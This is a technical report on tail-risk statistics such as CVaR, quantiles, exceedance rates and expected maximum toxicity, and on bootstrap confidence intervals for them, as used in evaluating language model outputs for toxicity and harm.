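# Measuring the worst cases of model evaluation scores: conditional value-at-risk, related tail measures and their confidence intervals

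## Scores, worst cases and sampling error

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few per cent of a set of outcomes. People who evaluate AI models use it and several related statistics because a model that behaves well on nearly every prompt can still produce a few very bad outputs, which barely change the average over all prompts. Evaluators estimate these statistics from a limited number of test prompts, so they need margins of error, which are harder to work out for worst cases than for averages.

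CVaR came to AI from finance and insurance. In the 1990s a popular measure of financial risk was value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to minimise the average loss beyond that point, and noted that the measure was becoming more common in insurance but was not yet a standard in finance. Mary Hardy and Julia Wirch did much to bring it to insurers, according to The Actuary's *An Exceptional Woman in the Actuarial World*. By the time of the actuaries' Risk Management Newsletter (2004), Canadian and US insurance regulators had adopted it under the name "conditional tail expectation". Bank regulators followed when the Basel Committee (2016) moved from value-at-risk to "expected shortfall", another name for CVaR. The rules that the Bank for International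 Settlements publishes apply it to the worst 2.5% of outcomes. In machine learning, *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) derived upper limits on CVaR for predictive models in general. A year later, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used CVaR to choose safe prompts for a language model, and Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used it to rank language models.

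### From prompts to scores

To evaluate a model, an evaluator sends it a list of prompts and passes each output to a scorer, which returns a number. Some scorers are classifiers built for one task, such as Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). Others are language models acting as judges, and their scales can be coarse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In this report, a higher score means a worse output unless a study uses the opposite convention.

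A condition is one model, prompt style, intervention or configuration whose scores someone wants to summarise or compare. Zollo and colleagues distinguish "loss", the score of a single output, from "risk", a number that summarises the scores of a whole population. The mean and CVaR are both risks in this sense.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which scorer produced it, because a 0.5 from one scorer need not match a 0.5 from another. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. Anyone who repeats an older toxicity evaluation that used it will then need a different scorer.

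Toxicity scores tend to be lopsided, with most outputs close to zero and a few far higher. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 Small, an early language model, continue sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 openings found in web text. The model continued each fragment once, for at most 20 tokens (word fragments), and they scored the continuations with Perspective. Most scores were near zero, but 4.2% were above 0.5, the level above which the study counts an output as unsafe.

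Newer models produce much less toxic text than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, but the distribution of their scores still has this shape. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran four more recent open models on the same prompts with a different classifier, Detoxify. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B had a mean score of 0.0027, while the worst tenth of its scores averaged 0.021, almost eight times as much. Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four, had a more extreme tail. Among the worst 1% of its scores on 30,000 prompts, 14% were above 0.9, or roughly 40 outputs.

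Evaluations usually sample one output per prompt, which can miss bad behaviour altogether. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they sampled one output per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer; when they sampled 10,000, 74.0% produced at least one.

### Two conditions with the same mean

The invented scores below come from two conditions, A and B, on the same 20 prompts.

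| Prompt | A | B | Prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
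| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Each column adds up to 2.60, so both conditions have a mean of 0.13. But A produced two severe outputs, on prompts 19 and 20, and B produced none, with a highest score of 0.40. Someone who sees only the means will call the two conditions equal. For a chatbot with many users, that would be a serious mistake, because the two outputs at 0.60 and 0.90 are the ones likely to do harm.

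The same thing happens with real models. Nitsure and colleagues ranked language models on instruction-following by mean win rate (how often a model beats the others, on average) and by methods that give weight to bad outcomes. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate and close to last by the other methods.

What number would show the difference between A and B? One candidate needs the idea of a distribution, which records, for every value x, the share of scores at or below x. In A, 90% of scores are at or below 0.20. Reading the distribution in the other direction gives a quantile. The quantile at level α is the smallest score that at least a fraction α of the scores do not exceed:

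Q(α) = the smallest x for which the share of scores ≤ x is at least α.

In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk. It suits rules of the form "nearly all outputs must be at least this good". Zollo and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies to have a toxicity score below 0.05, so the 0.925 quantile of the toxicity scores must be below 0.05.

With 20 scores, the 0.95 quantile is the 19th in ascending order. It is 0.60 for A and 0.35 for B, so A correctly looks worse. The 0.90 quantile is the 18th score, which is 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, so B looks worse. This happens because A's two severe outputs both score above the 0.90 quantile, and a quantile doesn't depend on how far above it those scores are. CVaR addresses this by averaging the scores in the tail.

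### Samples, populations and intervals

The evaluator usually wants to know about a population, meaning all the prompts of this kind that users might send, together with the scores the outputs would get. The 20 prompts are a sample from that population, and another 20 would have given a different mean. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's figure and the population's figure due to chance in which prompts were sampled.

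Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Surana and colleagues do not give the size of the RealToxicityPrompts subset they used, so it is hard to judge how precise their 4.2% is. If the subset held 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. With 10,000 prompts, it would be about 0.4 points.

A confidence interval expresses that margin as a range. An evaluator computes the range from the sample using a fixed procedure. If the sampling were repeated many times, a stated share of the resulting ranges, usually 95%, would contain the population's true value. The 95% describes the procedure because any single interval either contains the true value or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

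Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the confidence interval contains the true value. If a nominal 95% interval has only 80% coverage, results look more certain than they are, which is a real risk with worst-case statistics.

All of this assumes something like a random sample, but benchmark prompts are seldom random, since someone wrote or selected them. In an analysis of multiple-choice questions, engineers at the job-search company Indeed treated the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical larger set of similar ones. That is reasonable, but the resulting interval doesn't apply to users whose prompts look different. An ordinary interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the scorer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment during early training, states that its intervals reflect variation between prompts and leave out noise in the judge's labels.

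### The bootstrap for a mean

For a mean, textbook formulas give a confidence interval directly. For many other statistics the formulas are awkward or missing, and evaluators turn to the bootstrap, which replaces algebra with repeated computation. The ideal way to learn how much a mean varies would be to collect thousands of fresh samples from the population. Nobody can afford that, so the bootstrap lets the observed sample stand in for the population and draws new samples from it. For the mean of condition A it works like this:

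1. Start with the 20 observed scores.
2. Draw 20 scores from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will turn up two or three times and others not at all.
3. Compute the mean of the 20 drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every mean.
5. Sort the 10,000 means and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the two ends of a 95% interval.

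Putting the scores back matters. Without it, every draw would return the same 20 scores and the same mean.

The interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.24 for A and from about 0.09 to 0.18 for B. The two means are identical, but A's interval is roughly twice as wide because A's resampled mean depends heavily on how many times the 0.60 and the 0.90 are drawn.

The number of repetitions in step 4 depends on the computing time available. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, used 1,000. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* generally used 2,000, but used 10,000 for one set of results after finding that the intervals shifted with the random seed. More repetitions only make the ends of the interval more stable. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) states that the sample size remains the number of evaluated examples.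 Its smallest test set has only 45, so its intervals are wide regardless of the number of repetitions.

In practice nobody knows the true value, so checking whether 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time requires a simulation in which it is known. One simulation used an invented classifier with a true accuracy of 0.70, drew 2,000 samples of 200 inputs, and computed a bootstrap interval from each. The intervals contained 0.70 in 96.0% of samples, which differs from 95% by no more than the simulation's noise. Average width fell from 0.178 with 100 inputs to 0.090 with 400, so quadrupling the data roughly halved the width. Accuracy is an easy case, however, because it is an average of zeros and ones in which both are common, and no single input can move it far.

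### Why the worst scores are harder to pin down

The mean of 20 scores uses all of them, but the average of the worst 10% uses only the two highest, which in condition A are 0.60 and 0.90. If the output on prompt 20 had scored 0.20 instead of 0.90, the mean would drop from 0.13 to 0.095, while the average of the two highest scores would drop from 0.75 to 0.40, ten times as much. High scores also tend to lie far apart, while scores near zero cluster together, so the few scores that a tail statistic depends on are the most variable ones in the sample.

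The bootstrap shows this instability. About 36% of resamples from condition A omit the 0.90 score, and about 12% omit both severe scores. In that 12%, no score is worse than 0.20, so condition A looks harmless.

It is harder to account for bad outputs that are missing from the sample. If 4.2% of a model's outputs score above 0.5, as with GPT-2, then 42% of random sets of 20 prompts will contain no such output. Resampling one of those sets cannot make up for the missing outputs, because it only redraws scores already in the set. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for estimating tail measures from scarce data, because the direct estimate can be noisy and unreliable with few observations.

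Sampling error can remain large even with thousands of prompts. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model with random noise added to its inputs, using the tail index, a number that describes how slowly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts per version, each estimate used the worst 100 scores. The index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a large gap, but with 30,000 prompts the figures were 0.907 and 0.916. A tail index is more sensitive to sampling error than a tail average, so this is one of the worse cases. Zhou also made allowance for sampling error in tail averages. When testing whether two models were practically equal, Zhou allowed twice the margin for the average of the worst tenth of scores as for the mean, because that average varies more from sample to sample.

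## What conditional value-at-risk measures

CVaR at tail level α is the average of the worst fraction 1 − α of scores. At α = 0.90, CVaR is 0.75 for condition A and 0.375 for condition B, so A looks twice as bad as B, whereas B looks worse by the 0.90 quantile.

That is enough for most readers of an evaluation, but computing the number requires a stricter definition, because "the worst 5%" is ambiguous when many outputs share the score at the edge of the tail. The three definitions in use agree when scores are continuous, but one of them fails when scores tie.

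### Three definitions

Let X be the score of an output drawn at random from the population, and let E stand for an average over that population. The most obvious definition is the mean beyond the quantile:

mean beyond the quantile = E[X, given that X > Q(α)].

Rockafellar and Uryasev defined CVaR this way in 1999 only for continuous losses, where no single value has a positive probability.

A definition from Carlo Acerbi averages all the quantiles above α:

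CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also found that CVaR is the smallest value that a certain expression can take:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over q of q + E[(X − q)⁺]/(1 − α).

Here (X − q)⁺ is the amount by which a score exceeds q, or zero if it doesn't exceed q.

The two averages are equal for continuous scores because drawing an output at random is equivalent to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the score Q(u). Averaging Q(u) over every u above α therefore gives the average score of the outputs beyond the quantile.

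In the minimum formula, raising q by a tiny amount h increases the first term by h. It also reduces the excess by h for every output that scores above q, so the second term falls by h times the share of outputs above q, divided by 1 − α. The total therefore falls while that share exceeds 1 − α and rises once it is smaller, so the minimum is at the quantile. There, the second term equals the average excess of the tail scores over the quantile, and adding the quantile gives the average tail score.

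Condition A shows the formula at work, if its 20 scores stand for the whole population and α = 0.90:

| q | Average excess over q, divided by 0.10 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 0.10 | 0.735 | 0.835 |
| 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 |

The total reaches its minimum of 0.75, the average of the two worst scores, at every q from 0.20 to 0.60. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) prove in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that the lowest q that attains the minimum is always the quantile, which is 0.20 for A.

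This formula is useful for choosing a portfolio, or a model's settings, to minimize CVaR. You can search over q and the settings together, without computing a new quantile for each candidate.

### When scores tie

Ties are common in model evaluation. A judge with only five possible scores, like the one Angell and colleagues used, gives the same score to large groups of outputs, so the edge of the tail usually falls inside one of those groups.

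In condition B, five outputs score 0.10. At α = 0.70 the tail should hold the worst 30%, or six scores: 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and one of the 0.10s. Their average is 0.267. The 0.70 quantile is 0.10, and only five scores lie above it, so the mean of the scores above the quantile is 0.30, which is the average of the worst 25%. Including every score equal to the quantile doesn't fix this, because the average then covers ten outputs, half of the sample, and falls to 0.20.

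The other two definitions both give 0.267. Averaging the quantiles works because Q(u) equals 0.10 for u between 0.70 and 0.75, so the tied group gets exactly one-sixth of the weight. The minimum formula is lowest at q = 0.10, where the average excess divided by 0.30 is 0.167, for a total of 0.267. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that the two definitions agree for every distribution with a finite mean, with or without ties. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the solution as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile, so that CVaR includes just enough of the tied group to bring the tail up to 1 − α.

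Without this splitting, a small change in α can cause a large jump in the mean beyond the quantile. Moving α from 0.50 to 0.51 raises B's mean beyond the quantile from 0.20 to 0.30, but its CVaR only from 0.200 to 0.202. Two evaluators who chose nearly the same tail level could therefore publish quite different means, both correctly calculated.

### Pass/fail scores

The most extreme ties come from a scorer that returns only 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Let p be the failure rate. If p is smaller than 1 − α, the tail contains every failure and fills up with passes, so its average is p/(1 − α). If p is larger, the tail contains only failures and its average is 1. Hence

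CVaR(α) = min(1, p/(1 − α)).

Surana and colleagues counted 4.2% of GPT-2 continuations as unsafe. At α = 0.95, the CVaR is 0.042/0.05 = 0.84, which is the failure rate multiplied by 20, not a measure of how severe the failures are. For the same model, the CVaR would be 0.42 at α = 0.90 and 1 at α = 0.99.

CVaR therefore adds nothing to the failure rate when scores are pass/fail, and it can lose information. At α = 0.95, failure rates of 6% and 60% both give a CVaR of 1. Evaluators with pass/fail data should report the failure rate. This also applies to graded scores already converted to pass/fail at a threshold, because the conversion removes the differences in severity that CVaR is meant to measure.

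The mean beyond the quantile does even worse here. With p = 4.2% and α = 0.95, the quantile is 0. The mean of the scores above it is 1 for any nonzero failure rate up to 5%. The mean of the scores at or above it is 0.042, the ordinary average over all outputs.

### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and they called a measure that meets them coherent. Write ρ(X) for the risk of X. If higher scores are worse, the conditions are:

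- Monotonicity: if X is never higher than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for any positive number c.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c.

The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is a popular measure, but it violates monotonicity, as Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. Suppose higher scores are worse, and one model scores 1 on every prompt while another scores 1 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second model is never worse than the first, but its mean plus two standard deviations is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 1 for the first.

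The quantile's problem is subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together, and the same thing can happen with model outputs. Suppose an evaluator checks every output for insults and for leaks of private data, gives a 1 for each failure, and adds the two scores. Each failure occurs on 4% of outputs, never on the same output. At α = 0.95 the results are:

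| Measure | Insults | Leaks | Sum of the two risks | Risk of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean at or above the quantile | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
| CVaR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 |

The 0.95 quantile is 0 for both insults and leaks because each occurs in fewer than 5% of outputs. Together they affect 8% of outputs, so the 0.95 quantile of the combined score is 1. An evaluator who checked the quantile for each harm separately would pass a model that fails on 8% of outputs. CVaR is 0.80 for each harm and 1 for the combined score, which is less than the sum of the separate values, 1.60.

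The CVaR of the combined score is never more than the sum of the CVaRs of the insult and leak scores. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a short proof for samples. The insult scores of the k outputs with the highest combined scores cannot add up to more than the k highest insult scores in the whole sample, and the same holds for leak scores. Adding these two limits and dividing by k gives the result. The 2002 paper extends the proof to distributions in general.

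Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the quantile is coherent when losses follow a normal distribution, but toxicity scores are far too skewed for this result to apply.

### The case for CVaR over a quantile

The case rests on three premises, and someone can accept one without the others.

The first premise is that severity beyond the cutoff matters. Suppose A's two worst outputs had scored 0.21 and 0.22 instead of 0.60 and 0.90. The 0.90 quantile would still be 0.20, but CVaR would fall from 0.75 to 0.215. Acerbi and Tasche note that a quantile gives the smallest loss in the worst cases, which they describe as an odd thing to ask for. The premise is convincing when a score of 0.9 indicates more harm than a score of 0.3. It is weak when all that matters is whether an output crosses a legal or policy limit, and the share of outputs over the limit is then the better statistic.

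The second premise is that every bad case should count. The maximum score also reflects severity, but it depends on a single output, so a model with one output at 0.9 gets the same maximum as a model with 50 such outputs. CVaR gives equal weight to every output in the tail. Equal weighting is somewhat arbitrary, since an output just inside the tail counts as much as the worst one and an output just outside gets no weight. Someone who cares most about catastrophes may want weights that rise with the score.

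The third is that when two judges' scores for the same outputs are averaged output by output, the averaged score should not be riskier than the average of the two judges' risks. In the example of insults and leaks, suppose the two columns are the scores of two judges who each flag a different 4% of outputs. Each judge's 0.95 quantile is 0, but the quantile of their averaged score is 0.5. The CVaR of the averaged score is also 0.5, which is below the 0.80 for each judge.

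These premises favour CVaR over the quantile, but not over every other measure. The mean and the maximum are also coherent, as is a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail levels. According to Acerbi and Tasche, any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of scores can, in a certain sense, be built from CVaRs. Coherence doesn't determine how much of the tail to average, so the evaluator still has to decide that.

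### Scores are not money

The subadditivity axiom came from banking, where losses add up. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risks, and whose regulator wants to know that the bank as a whole then holds enough. Toxic replies to two different users do not combine into a single loss in this way, so it is unclear why evaluators should care about the axiom.

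Rockafellar offers a partial answer. He lets a "cost" be pollution or a safety hazard as well as money, and he replaces subadditivity with convexity, a condition on weighted averages. He also presents a version of coherence without positive homogeneity, a condition other researchers had questioned. Evaluators average scores across judges or across several outputs for one prompt, so convexity is meaningful for them even when adding scores is not.

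CVaR is an average, so it assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally important. Suppose one model's two worst outputs score 0.50 and 0.50, and another's score 0.10 and 0.80. The CVaRs are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first model looks worse. Squaring every score keeps all the outputs in the same order but changes the CVaRs to 0.25 and 0.325, so the second model now looks worse. A quantile depends only on order, so a change that preserves the order of the scores can't reverse its ranking of the models. If a judge's scores only rank outputs from better to worse, a quantile or a failure rate is easier to defend. CVaR needs a scale on which the size of a difference has some meaning, such as a probability or an estimated cost. The ordinary mean needs this too, so evaluators who already report means have no extra reason to reject CVaR on these grounds.

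### A single outlier can move it

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo raised this objection in finance, where a loss has no upper limit and one extreme observation can push an estimated CVaR arbitrarily high. Most model scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the tail average uses k scores, changing one score in the sample can move it by at most 1/k. With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.95, k is 50 and the limit is 0.02. With 20 prompts and α = 0.90, k is 2 and the limit is 0.5, so the objection matters in small samples.

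A change in one score can move the quantile more than it moves CVaR. If the output on prompt 1 in condition A had scored 1.00 instead of 0.01, CVaR at α = 0.90 would rise from 0.75 to 0.95. The quantile would rise from 0.20 to 0.60, because the score that was 19th in ascending order would become the 18th.

The sample quantile can remain unstable even in large samples. Acerbi and Tasche consider distributions with a gap exactly at the quantile, such as a pass/fail score with a failure rate of exactly 5% and α = 0.95. As the sample grows, the sample quantile keeps switching between 0 and 1, while the average of the tail converges to the true CVaR.

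A measure of worst cases should change if the model writes even one terrible output, but the change is an error if the scorer misread a harmless reply. Reading the outputs in the tail will usually show which happened, and this takes little time at k = 50.

### CVaR is not elicitable on its own

The last objection is more technical and concerns elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if some penalty, calculated from a forecast and the outcome, has its smallest expected value only when the forecast equals the statistic's true value. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. For the α-quantile, the penalty is α for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls short. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, explain that such penalties let people rank competing forecasts by their results.

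Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such penalty exists for CVaR, and a small example shows why. One model scores 0.5 on every output, and another scores 1 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest. At α = 0.90, both have a CVaR of 0.5. If a suitable penalty existed, 0.5 would be the best forecast for each model and also for a half-and-half pool of their outputs, because the expected penalty for the pool is the average of the two models' expected penalties. But the worst 10% of the pool consists of outputs that score 1 (2.5% of the pool) and outputs that score 0.5 (7.5% of the pool), so its CVaR is 0.625.

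(This doesn't contradict the premise about averaging. Pooling two sets of outputs is different from averaging two scores for the same output, and a pool can have a higher CVaR than either of its parts.)

Fissler and Ziegel got around this problem by showing that the quantile and CVaR are jointly elicitable under mild conditions, meaning that there are penalties whose expected value a forecaster minimises by reporting both honestly. The minimum formula partly explains why, since the quantile is the q that minimises the expression and CVaR is the minimum itself. Similarly, the mean minimises expected squared error, and the variance is the error that remains. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that this approach can compare only joint estimates of the quantile and CVaR.

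None of this matters for most model evaluations, because an evaluator who has 1,000 scores for each of two models can compute both CVaRs and compare them directly, with no forecast involved. It matters when someone builds a predictor of CVaR and has only individual outcomes to check it against. For example, a tool might take a prompt and predict the average of the worst 5% of a model's possible replies, but be tested on only one reply per prompt. To rank two such tools, the tester should have each one also predict the corresponding quantile, then score its two predictions together.

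### Conventions and names

The most damaging mistakes with CVaR probably come from mixing up notation. Some authors use α for the share of scores outside the tail, so the worst 5% is α = 0.95. Others, including Acerbi and Tasche, use α for the tail itself, so the same tail is α = 0.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper uses β for the level and α for the cutoff score.

A single paper can use both conventions. *Estimation of Expected Shortfall under Various Experimental Conditions* (Jurečková, Kalina and Večeř, 2022) gives a formula in which α is the share left out, but it reports a value of 2.154 for a standard normal distribution at "α = 0.04", which is the average of the worst 4%. With α = 0.04, the formula would average the worst 96% and give about 0.09.

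In the 20-prompt example, a program that defines α as the share of scores left out returns a CVaR of 0.90 for condition A at α = 0.95. If someone enters 0.05 instead, it averages the 19 highest scores and returns 0.136, barely above the mean of 0.13. When scores are as lopsided as A's, a CVaR that close to the mean probably means that α was entered under the wrong convention.

Which end of the scale counts as worst can also cause confusion. Acerbi and Tasche treat X as a profit, so their worst cases are the lowest values, and they put a minus sign in front of the average to turn it into a loss. The lowest scores are also the worst for helpfulness and accuracy. An evaluator can either average those lowest scores or flip the sign of every score and average the highest, but should say which. Averaging the lowest tenth of A's toxicity scores by mistake would give 0.01, wrongly suggesting that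 even A's worst scores are low.

Names are no safer. Acerbi and Tasche prefer "expected shortfall" because the word "conditional" suggests the mean beyond the quantile, which is a different quantity when scores tie. Rockafellar notes that a standard textbook in financial mathematics prefers "average value-at-risk", after the definition that averages quantiles. Several other names have been attached to more than one quantity:

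| Name | Means CVaR in | Means something else in |
|---|---|---|
| Tail conditional expectation | Jurečková and colleagues | Acerbi and Tasche: mean at or beyond the quantile |
| Tail value-at-risk | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002: mean at or above the quantile |
| Mean shortfall | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002: mean strictly above the quantile |
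| Mean excess loss | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002: average amount by which losses above the quantile exceed it |

For condition A at α = 0.90, CVaR is 0.75, the mean at or above the quantile is 0.57, and the average excess over the quantile is 0.55. When a paper uses one of these names, readers need the formula to know which quantity it reports. Evaluators can make this clear by describing the calculation in words, such as "the mean of the 50 highest of 1,000 toxicity scores".

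## Other summaries of the worst scores

Evaluators have several other ways to summarise bad outputs, and these can disagree with CVaR and with one another. Conditions A and B have the same mean, and which of them looks worse depends on the statistic:

| Statistic | Question it answers | A | B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.25 | How many outputs score above 0.25? | 10% | 15% | B |
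| Share above 0.50 | How many outputs score above 0.50? | 10% | 0% | A |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | Where do the worst 10% begin? | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Quantile, α = 0.95 | Where do the worst 5% begin? | 0.60 | 0.35 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.90 | How bad are the worst 10% on average? | 0.75 | 0.375 | A |
| Maximum | How bad is the worst output? | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Expected maximum of 10 draws | How bad is the worst of 10 random outputs, on average? | 0.57 | 0.33 | A |
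| Buffered probability at 0.25 | How large a group of the worst outputs averages 0.25? | 46% | 33% | A |

The share above a cutoff and the quantile can each reverse their ranking when the cutoff or level changes. The other four measures rank A worse at every setting where they don't reduce to the mean. Stochastic dominance, discussed below, explains why.

### Counting outputs above a cutoff

The exceedance rate is the share of scores above a cutoff c. It is easy to explain and suits legal or policy limits, but like the quantile, it does not measure how far above the cutoff a score lies.

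An exceedance rate and a quantile carry the same information. The share above c is at most 1 − α exactly when Q(α) is at most c, so "no more than 5% of outputs may score above 0.5" and "the 0.95 quantile may not exceed 0.5" are the same rule.

Many cutoffs do not come from a law or a policy. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers chose cutoffs study by study, often without reporting them. The scorer can also change while the cutoff stays fixed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of the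 37 models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A new scorer changes CVaR too, but an exceedance rate is especially sensitive when many scores lie close to the cutoff.

### The maximum and the expected maximum

The maximum is useful when a single failure would be unacceptable, and it identifies a specific output for the evaluator to read. It is a poor way to compare models because it tends to rise with the number of outputs tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this growth to predict the worst case among a large number of queries in deployment from a much smaller evaluation.

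Fixing the number of draws makes maxima comparable. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had each model continue every prompt 25 times, kept the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged those highest scores over all prompts. They called the result expected maximum toxicity. With K outputs per prompt, it is

expected maximum toxicity = (1/number of prompts) × the sum, over prompts, of the highest of the K scores.

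GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues also reported the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more, which was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for non-toxic ones.

Both numbers depend heavily on K. In a separate experiment, Gehman and colleagues gave the models no prompt, collected 10,000 outputs from each, and repeatedly drew n of them with replacement to estimate the average maximum. For GPT-2 it was 0.44 with 25 outputs and 0.65 with 100. The same calculation on the 20-prompt example gives:

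| Number of draws | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

So a figure for K = 10, the setting in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), isn't comparable with one for K = 25. PPLM, a method that steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, had the lowest expected maximum in the 2020 study. The caption of the results table gives 25 generations for every method, but according to the text, PPLM got only 10 because it was so slow. Some of its advantage may therefore come from taking the maximum over fewer generations.

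The number of answers sampled per request can also change how models rank. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers equally often when they answered each request once. With 10,000 answers per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, about ten percentage points less than Llama.

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's maximum score, so a few prompts with very high maximums may barely raise it. If one prompt in 100 has a maximum of 0.9 and the rest have a maximum of 0.1, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.108.

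Recent papers use these names loosely, so readers should also check the definitions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" for the average toxicity score, whereas *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses "toxicity rate" for what the 2020 study called toxicity probability. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) keeps the 25 generations but scores them with Detoxify, so its numbers aren't comparable with older ones from Perspective. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the mean of the 50 most toxic outputs, which is CVaR under another name, at a tail level that depends on the sample size. The top 50 of 1,000 outputs correspond to α = 0.95, and the top 50 of 10,000 to α = 0.995.

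### Buffered probability of exceedance

CVaR starts with a share of outputs and returns an average score. Buffered probability of exceedance starts with a score x and returns the share of worst outputs whose average is x. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, describe it as the inverse of CVaR and give a formula that also works when scores tie:

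buffered probability at x = the minimum over q < x of E[(X − q)⁺]/(x − q).

In condition A, the three worst scores average 0.567 and the four worst average 0.463, so for x = 0.50, the group that averages x must contain between three and four scores. The formula reaches its minimum at q = 0.15, where the average excess is 0.0625. Dividing this by x − q = 0.35 gives 0.179, or 17.9% of outputs. For condition B, the result is 0% because no output scores as high as 0.50.

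The buffered probability is never lower than the exceedance rate, since it adds outputs below x until the average comes down to x. The gap is larger when the worst scores lie further above x. At x = 0.25, A's exceedance rate is 10% and its buffered probability is 46%, because two very high scores can offset many low ones. B's figures are 15% and 33%. Norton and colleagues derive formulas for both quantities for standard distributions, which imply that the buffered probability is always about 2.7 times the exceedance rate for an exponential distribution. For a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 2, which has a heavier tail, it is 4 times the exceedance rate.

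The buffered probability suits an organisation that has chosen a tolerable score but not a tail level. The rule "the buffered probability at 0.5 must be at most 5%" is equivalent to "CVaR at α = 0.95 must be at most 0.5", so the two differ mostly in presentation.

### Spectral and entropic measures

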